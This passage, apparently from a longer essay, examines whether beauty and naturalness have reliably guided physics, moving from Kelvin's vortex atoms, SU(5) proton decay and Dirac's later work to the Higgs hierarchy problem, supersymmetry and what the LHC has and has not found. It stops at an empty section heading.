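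The British physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed in 1867 that atoms are rings and knots of swirling motion in the aether, a fluid that physicists believed filled all space. Hermann von Helmholtz had proved that such a vortex in a frictionless fluid lasts forever, which would explain why atoms do not wear out. Different knots could be different elements, and their vibrations could produce the colours of light that each element gives off. James Clerk Maxwell, who developed the theory of electromagnetism, praised the idea because it did not need a new force for each new fact. The theory was elegant, but nobody managed to calculate the properties of a single element from it, so it never made a prediction precise enough to justify much belief. Kelvin eventually lost confidence in it, and the discovery of the electron and physicists' abandonment of the aether ruled it out.

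Steady-state cosmology extended a symmetry that astronomers already assumed, that the universe looks much the same from every place. In 1948 Hermann Bondi, Thomas Gold and Fred Hoyle proposed that it also looks much the same at every time. They accepted that the universe is expanding, so they needed new matter to appear at roughly one hydrogen atom per cubic metre every billion years to keep the density constant. The extra symmetry gave astronomers something definite to test. If it held, distant regions, which we see as they were long ago, should resemble nearby ones. The symmetry turned out to be false: radio astronomers found that faint, distant sources were too numerous, and in 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson discovered microwave radiation left over from a hot early universe. *Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics* (Dijkstra, 2018) treats the 1965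 discovery as the result that settled the matter.

### SU(5) and the lifetime of the proton

The Standard Model describes the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces with three separate symmetries. In *Unity of All Elementary-Particle Forces* (1974), Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed that all three forces come from one interaction with a larger symmetry, SU(5). The fifteen matter particles of each family fit neatly into a set of five and a set of ten, and the theory explains why the proton's charge exactly balances the electron's. It also doubles the number of force-carrying particles from 12 to 24. Some of the new particles would turn the quarks inside protons into lighter particles, so protons would eventually decay.

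In the simplest version of SU(5), the average proton lasts about 10³¹ years before decaying into a positron and a neutral pion. *Search for Proton Decay via p → νK+* (2014) gives the uncertainty in this prediction as a factor of ten either way. Experimenters could test it by watching a large number of protons for a short time. *A Experimental Limit on Proton Decay* describes how experimenters watched 3,300 tons of water for 130 days with the IMB detector, an underground tank in Ohio. If the lifetime were 10³¹ years, about 39 protons would have decayed in this way, and the detector would have caught about 24 of them. It caught none, so the lifetime had to be more than 1.1 × 10³² years.

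Physics Today's *Proton decay not seen at predicted rate* (1983) said of the disappointing result, "it appears we will have to be patient", and physicists are still waiting. The Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan watched a much larger tank from 1996 to 2018, and *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0 and p → μ+π0* (2020) reports no candidates for the decay. *A Parameter Space Exploration of the Minimal SU(5) Unification* (2021) uses a Super-Kamiokande limit of 2.4 × 10³⁴ years, which is 2,400 times the central prediction and 240 times the top of the predicted range. *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0π0 and p → μ+π0π0* (2026) reports one candidate for each of two related decays that produce two pions, no more than expected from background. *Search for proton decay into a single charged antilepton and a massless* (2026) also reports no significant signal for decays that produce an invisible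 particle.

These results refute the simplest version of SU(5), but other unified theories survive. Some add particles or use larger symmetries, and they predict proton lifetimes of 10³² to 10³⁵ years for another type of decay. These theories lack some of the simplicity that made SU(5) attractive, and the wide range of their predictions makes unification much harder to refute. Branahl nevertheless defends the search for a unified theory. He thinks that the pattern of electric charges needs an explanation, and that the search is reasonable as long as the candidate theories suggest experiments.

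### What Einstein and Dirac did later

Einstein spent much of his last thirty years looking for a theory that would unite gravity with electromagnetism. In a 1933 lecture at Oxford he said that experience justified the belief that nature realises the simplest conceivable mathematical ideas. He tried an extra dimension of space and several new kinds of geometry. In 1929 Pauli predicted that Einstein would drop one of these theories within a year. Einstein dropped it after about two and admitted that Pauli had been right. None of the theories led to a confirmed prediction. In 1915 Einstein could check the equations of general relativity against Mercury's orbit, but he had no comparable measurement to test his unified theories against.

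In the 1930s, quantum electrodynamics, which Dirac had helped to found, predicted infinite values for quantities that should be finite. After the Second World War, Richard Feynman, Julian Schwinger and Sin-Itiro Tomonaga removed the infinities by absorbing them into the electron's measured mass and charge, a procedure called renormalization. Dirac rejected the theory because he found renormalization illogical and ugly. In Simply Charly's interview *In a Class of His Own*, Kragh says that Dirac spent about thirty years looking for an alternative without success, and that his principle of mathematical beauty "turned out to be a blind alley".

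Dirac was also struck by the similarity of two very large numbers. The electrical attraction between an electron and a proton is about 10³⁹ times stronger than their gravitational attraction, and the age of the universe is roughly the same number when measured in the time light takes to cross an electron. Dirac thought this could not be a coincidence and proposed that the two numbers always stay in proportion, so that gravity weakens as the universe ages. Gravity would now be weakening by about one part in 14 billion a year. Laser measurements of the Moon's distance have since ruled out a change even a hundredth as fast. Kragh says that Dirac would not admit he was wrong.

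In *Naturally Speaking*, Giudice (2008) describes a simpler explanation from the physicist Robert Dicke. Living things need elements that form inside stars, so nobody can observe the universe until stars have had time to make them. Stars live a very long time because gravity is so weak, so anyone who measures the age of the universe will find a very large number. Dirac had seen a real pattern, but he was wrong to think that explaining it required gravity to change.

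Kragh's verdict on these later decades is hard to dispute. Including 1928 may make the beauty principle look better, but Dirac was then trying to reconcile two successful theories, which greatly limited the equations he could write down.

### Weyl's equation and mirror symmetry

Dirac's equation describes the electron with four components. In 1929 Weyl noticed that for a particle without mass, it splits into two separate two-component equations, either of which would be enough on its own. Each is about as simple as an equation for a particle with spin can be. But a particle that obeys just one of them always spins in the same sense relative to its direction of travel, like a screw with a left-handed thread. Its mirror image would be right-handed, and the equation has no right-handed version of the particle.

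Pauli rejected Weyl's equation in 1933 because it distinguished between left and right, and nearly all physicists then believed that the laws of nature do not. No experiment had tested this symmetry for the weak force, which causes some radioactive decays, but few people noticed this until Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang pointed it out in 1956. Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues then cooled radioactive cobalt to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero and lined up the spins of its nuclei with a magnetic field. If the symmetry held, equal numbers of electrons would come out along the spin and against it, and Pauli had offered to bet a large sum on that result. Most of the electrons came out against the spin, which showed that the weak force does distinguish between left and right.

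Within months of Wu's result, which became public in January 1957, several physicists had revived Weyl's equation to describe the neutrino, a very light particle that feels the weak force. Physicists later found that neutrinos have a small mass, so the equation is only approximately right for them. But the Standard Model still treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently. Weyl had died in December 1955. Branahl quotes him as saying of truth and beauty that "when I had to choose one or the other, I usually chose the beautiful".

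Weyl's equation can be seen as a victory for beauty, although Pauli's objection to it was aesthetic too. Weyl valued a short equation and Pauli valued mirror symmetry, and neither preference could settle who was right about the weak force. Mirror symmetry also had evidence behind it, since it holds for gravity and electromagnetism. The mistake was to assume that it held for the weak force as well, which nobody had checked.

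### Whether beauty is always a form of simplicity

Branahl argues that four aesthetic criteria (simplicity, symmetry, elegance and inevitability) come down to simplicity. A symmetry makes a theory simpler because it reduces the information needed to describe a system. An elegant theory is simple because it starts from few principles. A theory seems inevitable when its laws follow so strictly from a few principles that no part could be changed. But the meaning of simplicity has shifted. Newton's successors wanted few kinds of things and few causes, while particle physicists now want few principles and accept many particles in return. Branahl concludes that past successes give little support to today's criterion, because earlier physicists were following a different one. He considers mathematics a more dependable guide because its role in physics has stayed stable.

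The cases support much of this. Kepler sought simplicity in geometry, and Kelvin sought it in a single fluid. Dirac mistook the holes for protons while trying to reduce the number of particles, whereas Georgi and Glashow doubled the number of force carriers to get a single symmetry. The dispute between Weyl and Pauli also fits, since each could have called his own position simpler.

But a shift in the meaning of beauty does not explain why some of the theories failed, because the same idea of beauty can lead to both a success and a failure. Gell-Mann's 1962 prediction of the omega-minus and Georgi and Glashow's 1974 proposal of SU(5) relied on the same type of mathematical symmetry. Dirac made both of his 1931 predictions in one paper, guided by the same taste. Even if the idea of beauty had never changed, physicists would still need another way to tell the successes from the failures.

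Branahl suggests trusting a symmetry more when physicists discover it while developing a theory than when they impose it from the start. This test separates Gell-Mann's scheme from SU(5), but Dirac and Einstein succeeded with symmetries they imposed. A better test may be how much evidence a principle already had in the area where the physicist applied it. Physicists had a great deal of evidence for relativity when Dirac imposed it on the electron, but none that the universe looks the same at all times.

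Hossenfelder argues instead that the great breakthroughs came from resolving contradictions, such as the one between special relativity and Newton's gravity, and that beauty was at most a personal motive. Her explanation fits general relativity and Dirac's equation well, but it doesn't fit the omega-minus. It is also easier to apply in hindsight. Dirac thought the infinities in quantum electrodynamics were a contradiction that called for a revolution, and he worked on them for decades without success.

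Her colleagues reply, as Weinberg did with his example of a horse breeder, that their sense of beauty comes from experience, because the most fundamental theories in physics, general relativity and the Standard Model, are beautiful in specific ways. One theory as important as general relativity can make up for many failed attempts, which is a good reason to let some physicists pursue beautiful ideas. It is a weaker reason to believe those ideas before anyone has tested them, since Einstein also produced unified theories that failed.

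The reply also leaves out successful theories that physicists found ugly, including Kepler's ellipses and quantum electrodynamics. Hossenfelder adds that Maxwell was uneasy about his theory of electric and magnetic fields because physicists of his day expected a beautiful theory to have a mechanical model. Physicists now admire his equations for their symmetry. McAllister (1996), in *Beauty & Revolution in Science*, thinks success shapes scientists' taste in this way, and concludes that the evidence does not show that physicists have found any lasting link between beauty and truth.

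## The naturalness argument in particle physics and its early successes

Naturalness is more exact than Dirac's standard of beauty, which he never defined precisely enough to compare with a measurement. Since the late 1970s, particle physicists have used naturalness to estimate the energy at which the Standard Model should fail and new particles should appear. They expected the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), an accelerator at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, to reach that energy, partly because the same reasoning seemed to have worked in older cases.

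### Why the Higgs boson's mass is a puzzle

The Higgs field fills all of space, and particles such as electrons and quarks get their mass by interacting with it. The Higgs boson is a ripple in this field. Experimenters at the LHC discovered it in 2012, and its mass is 125 GeV. The GeV is a unit of both energy and mass, and 1,000 GeV make a TeV. A proton's mass is about 0.94 GeV.

In quantum theory, a particle's measured mass has two parts. One is the bare mass, a number in the theory's equations. The other comes from short-lived fluctuations in the fields around the particle, which physicists describe as virtual particles. These fluctuations can have any energy up to a limit, Λ, above which the theory no longer holds. Nobody knows the value of Λ for the Standard Model. It could be the mass of an undiscovered particle or the Planck scale, about 10¹⁹ GeV, where the quantum effects of gravity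 become strong.

The value of Λ makes little difference to the masses of most particles, but fluctuations change the Higgs boson's squared mass by an amount proportional to Λ². *Naturally Speaking* compares this to putting a slow particle into a hot gas. Collisions soon give the particle about as much energy as the gas particles have, and fluctuations similarly push the Higgs boson's mass towards Λ.

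The top quark has the largest effect, because it is the heaviest known particle and the Higgs boson interacts most strongly with heavy particles. Peskin (2025), in *What is the Hierarchy Problem?*, writes the energy of the Higgs field Φ as μ²|Φ|² + λ|Φ|⁴. In this convention the Higgs boson's squared mass is −2μ², so a mass of 125 GeV makes μ² about −7,800 GeV². The top quark's contribution to μ² is

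−(3y²/8π²) Λ²

where y, the strength of the top quark's interaction with the Higgs field, is close to 1. The factor in front of Λ² is then about 0.038. If Λ is 10 TeV, the top quark contributes about −3,800,000 GeV². Everything else, including the bare value, has to add up to about +3,792,000 GeV² to leave −7,800. Two numbers with no known connection would have to match to about one part in 490.

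| Λ | Top quark's contribution to μ², in GeV² | Size relative to the actual μ² |
|---|---|---|
| 500 GeV | −9,500 | 1.2 |
| 1 TeV | −38,000 | 4.9 |
| 10 TeV | −3,800,000 | 490 |
| Planck scale | −5.5 × 10³⁶ | 7 × 10³² |

Other particles offset a little of this, and with them included, Giudice (2013), in *Naturalness after LHC8*, puts the correction at (Λ/500 GeV)² times the Higgs boson's squared mass, or 400 times if Λ is 10 TeV. If Λ is the Planck scale, the two numbers have to agree to almost 33 digits. *Naturally Speaking* likens this to balancing a pencil as long as the solar system on a tip one millimetre wide. Physicists call this the hierarchy problem, after the enormous gap between the Higgs boson's mass and the Planck scale.

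Some people are not troubled by it, because experiments measure only the total, never the bare value or the correction separately, and renormalization absorbs one into the other. Peskin says that many students also point to dimensional regularization, a standard calculation method in which the Λ² terms never appear. He replies that any heavier particle that affects the Higgs boson brings back a term of the same form, with the particle's mass in place of Λ. That term is a real physical effect that no choice of method removes.

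Peskin's reply works only if such particles exist. Craig (2022), in *Naturalness*, agrees that the Standard Model on its own has no hierarchy problem, and Giudice says that one cannot even state the problem without a second, much larger mass. Unified theories such as SU(5) contain very heavy particles, and from 1976 physicists realised that these theories needed fine-tuning of more than one part in 10²⁴ to keep the Higgs boson light. Most physicists also expect gravity to produce a correction as large as the Planck scale, but Giudice points out that nobody has proved this, since nobody can yet do the full calculation.

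### Several meanings of naturalness

Borrelli and Castellani (2019), in *The Practice of Naturalness*, call naturalness "a hazily defined notion" that has changed repeatedly over more than four decades. In Dirac's version, the simplest, a theory's pure numbers should all be close to 1, as Fischer (2023) describes it in *Naturalness and the Forward-Looking Justification of Scientific Principles*. The Higgs boson's mass fails this test when measured in units of the Planck scale, but so does the electron's, which is even smaller.

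The Dutch physicist Gerard 't Hooft proposed a weaker rule in lectures in 1979. A number may be very small only if setting it to zero would give the theory an extra symmetry. The electron's mass meets this condition. If it were zero, left-handed and right-handed electrons would be independent of each other, which is a symmetry. Fluctuations cannot break a symmetry of the equations, so they would leave a massless electron massless. Their effect on the electron's mass must therefore be proportional to that mass, and a small mass stays small. The Higgs boson has no spin and so no handedness, and nothing in the Standard Model limits its mass in this way. 't Hooft presented his rule as a conjecture. *The life cycle of scientific principles* (Dardashti, Fischer and Harlander, 2025) quotes him as writing, "We now conjecture that the following dogma should be followed".

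In 1988 Riccardo Barbieri and Gian Giudice offered a way to measure fine-tuning. They asked how much a quantity that experimenters can measure changes when one of the theory's inputs changes slightly. For an input a, and with the squared mass of the Z boson (a carrier of the weak force) as the measured quantity, the sensitivity is

Δ = |(a/M²) × ∂M²/∂a|

and a theory's score is the largest Δ among its inputs. A Δ of 10 means that a 1% change in the input changes the result by 10%, and physicists describe this as 10% tuning. A Δ of 100 is 1% tuning. The same sum works for μ². If Λ is 10 TeV, raising the bare value by 1% adds about 38,000 GeV² and moves μ² from −7,800 to about +30,000. That is a change of roughly 490%, so Δ is about 490. The change of sign also matters, because the Higgs field gives particles mass only if μ² is negative.

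Physicists who use this measure have to make a subjective choice about how much tuning to allow. Barbieri and Giudice set the limit at 10, while Dardashti and colleagues cite a 2023 proposal that allows a million. *Naturally Speaking* adds that the calculation varies the inputs independently, although a deeper theory might link them.

Others describe naturalness as the expectation that physics at large scales should not depend delicately on physics at much smaller ones. Giudice points out that Newton could calculate the Moon's orbit without knowing about the quarks inside the Moon. Williams, in *Two Notions of Naturalness*, thinks this is the best-supported meaning of the word, because physicists routinely build theories that cover only a limited range of energies. He distinguishes it from a statistical meaning, in which a theory is natural if its parameters have probable values. The statistical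 meaning requires a probability for each possible value of a constant of nature. Bain (2019), in *Why be Natural?*, doubts that physicists can justify any particular choice of these probabilities, or even the assumption that they exist. The same problem affects MacKay's penalty for fine-tuning, which also depends on such probabilities.

These definitions can give different answers about the same number. The strong force, which holds quarks together, could in principle act differently on matter and the mirror image of antimatter, to a degree set by a number called θ. Measurements of the neutron show that θ is below about 10⁻¹⁰. Setting it to zero would not add a symmetry to the Standard Model, because the weak force also acts differently on the two, so θ fails 't Hooft's rule. But as Craig explains, fluctuations of the known particles hardly change θ. A small θ therefore needs no delicate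 cancellation unless undiscovered particles also affect it.

The proton's mass causes the opposite disagreement. The strong force gets stronger very slowly as energy falls, and the proton's mass depends on the energy at which the force becomes strong enough to bind quarks. A proton can therefore be 10¹⁹ times lighter than the Planck scale without any very small number in the equations, and Craig calls this a triumph for naturalness. Yet a 1% change in the strength of the force at the Planck scale would change the proton's mass by roughly half. That sensitivity would be well over Barbieri and Giudice's limit for tuning.

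### How supersymmetry answers the problem

Supersymmetry gives each known particle a partner whose spin differs by half a unit. The top quark has spin 1/2, and its partners, the stops, have spin 0. Fluctuations of particles with spin 1/2 and spin 0 affect μ² with opposite signs. Supersymmetry also fixes how strongly the stops interact with the Higgs field, so that they contribute +(3y²/8π²)Λ², which cancels the top quark's contribution for any Λ. The same happens for every other particle and its partner. The theory also passes 't Hooft's test, because the Higgs boson has a partner with spin 1/2, and the symmetry that keeps this partner light keeps the Higgs boson light too.

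If the symmetry were exact, each partner would weigh the same as the known particle, and experimenters would have found the electron's partner long ago. The partners must therefore be heavier, and then the cancellation is incomplete. What remains is about

−(3y²/8π²) m² ln(Λ²/m²)

where m is the mass of the stops. The fine-tuning now depends mainly on m. For stops of 1 TeV, the part before the logarithm is 38,000 GeV², about five times the actual μ², and heavier stops quickly make matters worse. This is why physicists expected the new particles near 1 TeV. Even that was generous. If Λ is near the energy of unified theories, the logarithm is about 60, and Giudice estimates that stops of only 600 GeV would produce a correction 100 times the Higgs boson's squared mass.

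Supersymmetry had the advantage that nobody had invented it for this purpose. Julius Wess and Bruno Zumino published the first supersymmetric theory in four dimensions in 1974, and according to Fischer, physicists connected it with naturalness only in the early 1980s. Other proposals made the Higgs boson a composite of smaller particles or added dimensions to space. Peskin says these also needed new particles, but with looser limits on their masses, of about 1 to 3 TeV. Naturalness therefore led physicists to expect new particles in this range even if supersymmetry was wrong.

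Before the LHC started, physicists had already seen one prediction based on naturalness fail. *Naturally Speaking* recalls that physicists who allowed no worse than 10% tuning had predicted that LEP2, an earlier collider at CERN, would discover supersymmetry. It closed in 2000 without doing so. By 2008 the surviving supersymmetric theories needed tuning of a few per cent, as did nearly every other proposed solution. Many physicists accepted a little more tuning. That is reasonable if the 10% limit was only a rough guide, but it also meant that no single failure could count decisively against naturalness.

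### The positron and the rho meson

Defenders of naturalness often point to three older cases. In each, a calculation with the known particles gives too large a result unless something new appears below a certain energy, and something new does appear there. The table also includes the energy of empty space, where the same reasoning fails.

| Quantity | Something new should appear below | What physicists found | Was it known before the calculation? |
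|---|---|---|---|
| Electron's mass | 70 MeV | Positron, 0.5 MeV | Yes |
| Difference between pion masses | 850 MeV | Rho meson, 775 MeV | Yes |
| Difference between kaon masses | 2–3 GeV | Charm quark, 1.2 GeV | No |
| Energy of empty space | 0.003 eV | Nothing | No discovery |

If we picture the electron as a small charged sphere, then the smaller the sphere, the more energy its electric field contains. That energy counts towards the electron's mass. Below a radius of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres, roughly the size of an atomic nucleus, the field's energy alone would account for more than the electron's measured mass. Experiments show that the electron is much smaller, so either something cancels nearly all of the field's energy, or new physics appears at about 70 MeV, the energy that corresponds to a distance of 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres.

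The positron provides the new physics. In the 1930s Victor Weisskopf calculated that fluctuations involving positrons cancel most of the correction. The remaining correction grows only with the logarithm of Λ, and is about 18% of the electron's mass even if Λ is the Planck scale. But Anderson had already discovered the positron, and nobody had used the electron's mass to predict it.

Weisskopf did make one forward-looking argument. In 1939 he found that the correction for charged particles without spin grows with Λ², as it does for the Higgs boson. Williams quotes his suggestion that a theory of such particles "must involve new features" above a certain energy, which works out to roughly ten times the particle's mass.

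The pion, discovered in 1947, is a particle of this type. Charged pions are slightly heavier than neutral ones because the electric field around them adds energy. The difference between their squared masses should be (3α/4π)Λ², where α, the strength of electromagnetism, is about 1/137. The measured difference is (35.5 MeV)², so Λ can be at most about 850 MeV. Another particle, the rho meson, has a mass of 775 MeV, and near that energy it becomes clear that a pion is made of smaller parts. This agrees well with Weisskopf's suggestion. However, *Implications of the Higgs Boson and the LHC for the MSSM* (2013) states that nobody predicted the rho's mass in this way. Giudice likewise writes, for historical accuracy, that naturalness "could have given" physicists the right hint in such cases.

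Craig lists more successes because he includes the masses of all the other particles with spin 1/2. These masses are much weaker evidence, because a mass of zero always adds a symmetry for such particles. 't Hooft's rule therefore allows them any small mass, and no measurement of an electron's or a quark's mass could have shown the rule to be wrong.

In a 1970 article, the American physicist Kenneth Wilson made the bolder prediction that elementary particles without spin should not exist at the energies experimenters could reach, because no symmetry would keep them light. According to *Naturally Speaking*, he withdrew the claim in 2004 and called it a "blunder". Experiments have since found the Higgs boson, which is, as far as anyone can tell, an elementary particle without spin.

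### The charm quark

The best case for naturalness involves kaons, short-lived particles that contain a strange quark or its antiparticle. Two types of neutral kaon differ in mass by only 7 parts in 10¹⁵. With only the three quarks known in the 1960s (up, down and strange), fluctuations involving the weak force should separate the two masses by an amount proportional to Λ². The measured difference is so small that Λ can be no more than about 2 GeV by the formula in *Naturally Speaking*, or 3 GeV by Craig's. The theory of the weak force therefore had to change at a surprisingly low energy.

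A possible solution already existed in charm, a fourth quark that James Bjorken and Sheldon Glashow had proposed in 1964. According to Appelquist (2024), their motive was similarity to the leptons, the family that includes the electron, of which physicists then knew four. This was an aesthetic argument, unrelated to kaon masses. In 1970 Glashow, John Iliopoulos and Luciano Maiani showed that the charm quark's effect on the kaons would cancel the up quark's, apart from a remainder that depends on the difference between the two quarks' squared masses. The same cancellation explained why neutral kaons almost never decay into two muons, the electron's heavier relatives.

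Maiani recalls in *The Rise of Particle Physics* (2025) that the low limit on Λ was the problem the three of them argued about at Harvard from November 1969. By January they were convinced they had to modify the theory of the weak force. His account supports the defenders of naturalness because it shows physicists changing a theory for this reason nine years before 't Hooft stated his rule.

In 1974 Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee used the remainder to estimate the charm quark's mass. Appelquist notes that their abstract gave only an upper limit of 5 GeV, although the kaon mass difference implied about 1.5 GeV. That November two teams announced a new particle, which physicists later identified as a charm quark bound to its antiparticle. The charm quark's mass turned out to be about 1.2 GeV.

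This was a real prediction, but it was less precise than comparing 1.5 with 1.2 suggests. The formula is approximate, and the review *Kaon and Charm Physics* warns that its accuracy "cannot be taken too seriously". When Gaillard and Lee revisited the calculation in *Comment on calculations of the KL→μμ̄ decay rate in gauge theories* (1976), they still said only that the kaon masses limit the charm quark to a few GeV. Gaillard writes in *Probing New Physics* that the 1970 proposal already suggested a mass of about a GeV, and that two Soviet physicists, Arkady Vainshtein and Iosif Khriplovich, had partly "scooped" her and Lee with similar conclusions.

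Scholars disagree about whether charm was a success for naturalness. *Naturally Speaking* maintains that Gaillard and Lee used the same argument that physicists later applied to the Higgs boson. Bain accepts charm, alone among the three older cases, as a prediction. Dardashti and colleagues, by contrast, say that physicists applied the principle to charm retrospectively, after they had adopted it for the Higgs boson. Carretero Sahuquillo (2018), in *Successes of Naturalness*, complains that scholars have hardly re-examined these successes, especially charm, or asked how they relate to the Higgs boson.

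Gaillard and Lee had a definite theory in which the difference between the kaon masses was finite and depended on one unknown, the charm quark's mass, so they could solve for it much as astronomers worked out Neptune's position from the motion of Uranus. They had to assume that no other large effect happened to cancel charm's, which is a modest form of naturalness. The Higgs boson's mass, by contrast, is an input to the Standard Model, and physicists had no agreed theory from which to calculate it. Charm is good evidence that a calculation that gives far too large an answer may be missing a particle, but weaker evidence that every unexplained cancellation has such a cause.

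### The energy of empty space

Quantum fluctuations should also give empty space an energy. In general relativity this energy acts as a cosmological constant, a term that makes the expansion of the universe accelerate. Astronomers discovered this acceleration in 1998 and inferred the energy from it. If fluctuations go up to the Planck scale, Craig's estimate of the energy is about 10¹²⁰ times larger than the measured value. Even without the terms that depend on the cutoff Λ, which critics of the Higgs argument recommend leaving out, the top quark alone contributes about 10⁵³ times too much.

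To avoid such a cancellation, new physics would have to appear at about 0.003 eV. This is far below the energy of a particle of visible light, about 2 eV, and physicists have studied this range thoroughly without finding anything that would reduce the energy of empty space. Exact supersymmetry would make this energy zero, but supersymmetry is clearly not exact at everyday energies. Bain counts the cosmological constant as one of three "spectacular" failures of naturalness, along with θ and the Higgs boson's mass.

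Craig thinks that virtual particles probably do produce gravity. Fluctuations measurably shift the energy levels of hydrogen, and every other known form of energy produces gravity. Giudice responds that the problem involves gravity in a way that ordinary particle physics cannot handle, so a solution may come from somewhere else. But *Naturally Speaking* acknowledges that if the reasoning fails for empty space, physicists cannot be sure that it holds for the Higgs boson.

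In 1987 Steven Weinberg gave another explanation for the small value of the cosmological constant, similar to Dicke's answer to Dirac's large numbers. Suppose there are many universes, or many distant regions of one, with different cosmological constants. Where the constant is large, space expands too fast for matter to gather into galaxies, and without galaxies there are no stars, planets or observers. Observers will therefore always measure a fairly small value.

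Weinberg used this argument to calculate an upper limit on the energy density of empty space. The oldest quasars then known showed that matter had begun to gather when the universe was at most a fifth of its present size, and so at least 5³, or 125, times denser. The energy density of empty space could not have been much greater than the density of matter at that time. The detailed calculation gives a limit of about 410 times today's density of matter. Eleven years later, astronomers found a value two to three times today's density.

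Many physicists regard this as a successful prediction, since nearly everyone else had expected either an enormous number or exactly zero. But the measured value is more than a hundred times below the limit. When an earlier galaxy survey seemed to put the value over a thousand times below the limit, Weinberg wrote that if this was right, the need for observers could not explain why the constant was so small. The survey was wrong, but Craig remarks that it is not obvious why missing by a factor of a hundred should be so much better than missing by a factor of a thousand. The limit also assumes that only the cosmological constant varies. If the early universe could also have been lumpier, galaxies would have formed sooner and survived a much larger constant.

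Before Weinberg's argument, most physicists saw a very precise cancellation as a sign of undiscovered particles. But if the cosmological constant is small only because observers could not exist otherwise, the Higgs boson's mass might have a similar explanation, and the LHC might find no new particles.

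## The Large Hadron Collider as a test of naturalness

Most of the cases so far were chosen by people who already knew how they had turned out. The LHC offers better evidence because physicists said in advance what they expected it to find, often giving particle masses and sometimes dates.

### What physicists expected

Physicists who applied naturalness to supersymmetry expected its new particles, the superpartners, to weigh about 1 TeV or less. Other evidence gave a similar figure, as Constantin, Kraml and Mahmoudi (2025) recall in *The LHC has ruled out Supersymmetry*, where they reject the title's claim. In 2007 and 2008 several teams fitted simple versions of supersymmetry to precise measurements of known particles and to the amount of dark matter in the universe. The fits suggested that the collider's first runs would reach the superpartners.

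Another encouraging sign came from the strengths of the forces, which change with energy. In his memoir *The BSM Rollercoaster, 1980–2000*, Dimopoulos (2026), who helped develop the simplest realistic supersymmetric theory, recalls the excitement of 1991, when new measurements showed that the strengths of the three forces come close to meeting at high energy in the Standard Model but clearly miss. With superpartners added, they meet at about 2 × 10¹⁶ GeV to within a few per cent. Many physicists concluded that they were already seeing the indirect effects of superpartners. But Dimopoulos notes that this result hardly depends on the masses of the superpartners without spin, such as the stops. The strict limit on the stops' mass came from naturalness.

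At a meeting in Copenhagen in 2000, some physicists also bet on whether experimenters would discover supersymmetry within ten years. The collider started late, so in 2011 they extended the deadline to June 2016. According to NBIA (2016), the institute that hosted the meetings, everyone could change sides at that point, but few did. Quanta Magazine's *Supersymmetry Bet Settled With Cognac* (2016) reports that 20 physicists had signed "yes" in 2011 and 24 had bet against them. Each loser owed a bottle of cognac worth at least $100.

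In 2009, the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek bet $1,000 that the collider would detect a superpartner by July 2015. *Frank Wilczek pays up on bet over finding superparticles at the LHC* (Physics Today, 2016) reports that he conceded in August 2016, after a one-year extension. Gizmodo reported that he then bet 100 chocolate Nobel Prizes on a discovery by 2019. No superpartner had appeared by then.

These bets recorded expert opinion before the result was known, which historical lists of beautiful theories rarely do. They also show that experts disagreed, since fewer than half of the Copenhagen signers expected supersymmetry to appear. But the signers were not a random sample of physicists, and the bets concerned only supersymmetry. A physicist could have trusted naturalness but bet against supersymmetry because she expected a different kind of new particle.

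### What the collider found

The mass of the Higgs boson, 125 GeV, itself counted against natural supersymmetry. The Standard Model does not predict this mass, but in the simplest realistic supersymmetric theory the Higgs boson can weigh no more than the Z boson, 91 GeV, without the effects of fluctuations. Since 91² is about 8,300 and 125² is about 15,600, fluctuations have to supply nearly half of the squared mass. Their contribution grows only slowly with the mass of the stops, so the stops have to be heavy. Constantin and colleagues put the average stop mass at 3 TeV or more, unless the two kinds of stop mix by a particular amount. Fischer cites an estimate of 8 TeV, which would require fine-tuning of one part in 10,000.

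Physicists also searched for superpartners directly with the collider's two largest detectors, ATLAS and CMS. In many versions of supersymmetry, the lightest superpartner is stable and leaves the detector unseen, so physicists look for collisions in which some momentum seems to be missing. They have found no superpartners. As of spring 2025, the highest lower limits on their masses were about 2.4 TeV for the partners of the gluon (gluinos) and of the four lightest quarks, about 1.3 TeV for stops, and about 1 TeV for the partners of the Higgs boson, the photon and the carriers of the weak force. Physicists also have not found the particles that a composite Higgs boson or extra dimensions would require.

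The limits on superpartners assume simple theories with two or three new particles, which often decay in only one way. In a more realistic theory, superpartners can decay in many ways, and the signal may be spread too thinly to notice. Constantin and colleagues describe a version of supersymmetry with 19 free parameters in which gluinos of 1 TeV and stops of 400 GeV are still possible. This shows that light superpartners could have escaped detection, but not that they probably did. ATLAS and CMS have also seen slightly more collisions with low-energy electrons and muons than expected. Light superpartners could explain the excess, but it may be a statistical accident.

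### How much fine-tuning the limits imply

The table below divides the stops' correction to the Higgs boson's parameter μ², calculated with the previous section's formula, by the actual size of μ², about 7,800 GeV². It gives this ratio for a low value of Λ, the unknown energy at which the superpartners acquire their masses, and for a value near the energy where the forces seem to meet. A ratio of 500 means that other terms must cancel the correction to about one part in 500.

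| Mass of the stops | Ratio if Λ is 100 TeV | Ratio if Λ is 2 × 10¹⁶ GeV |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TeV | 45 | 300 |
| 1.3 TeV (highest direct limit) | 70 | 500 |
| 3 TeV | 300 | 2,600 |
| 8 TeV | 1,600 | 18,000 |

All these ratios are well above 10, the limit that Barbieri and Giudice set in 1988. But defenders of supersymmetry often use a more lenient measure, which the physicist Howard Baer and two colleagues applied in 2015. In supersymmetry, half of the Z boson's squared mass, about 4,160 GeV², is a sum of positive and negative terms. The measure divides the largest term by 4,160 GeV². One term is the squared mass of the higgsino, the Higgs boson's partner, so a higgsino of 350 GeV gives a score of 29. Baer and his colleagues accept scores up to 30. They conclude that stops and gluinos can weigh several TeV without raising the score much, because they affect the sum only indirectly, while higgsinos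 should weigh no more than about 200 to 400 GeV. Higgsinos this light are hard to detect at the LHC.

The more lenient measure gives lower scores because it uses the values of the terms at low energy. It ignores any large cancellation between a term's value at high energy and later corrections. Its defenders reply that these quantities may come from a common source, in which case their cancellation is no coincidence. Barbieri and Giudice's measure gives the same answer when its inputs are independent. This is reasonable, but nobody knows which inputs are independent, so the lenient measure assumes that an unknown theory links them so that they cancel. A theory with stops of 1.3 TeV and higgsinos of 350 GeV could be tuned to one part in 30 with that assumption, or one part in 500 without it.

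### Whether the argument ever worked

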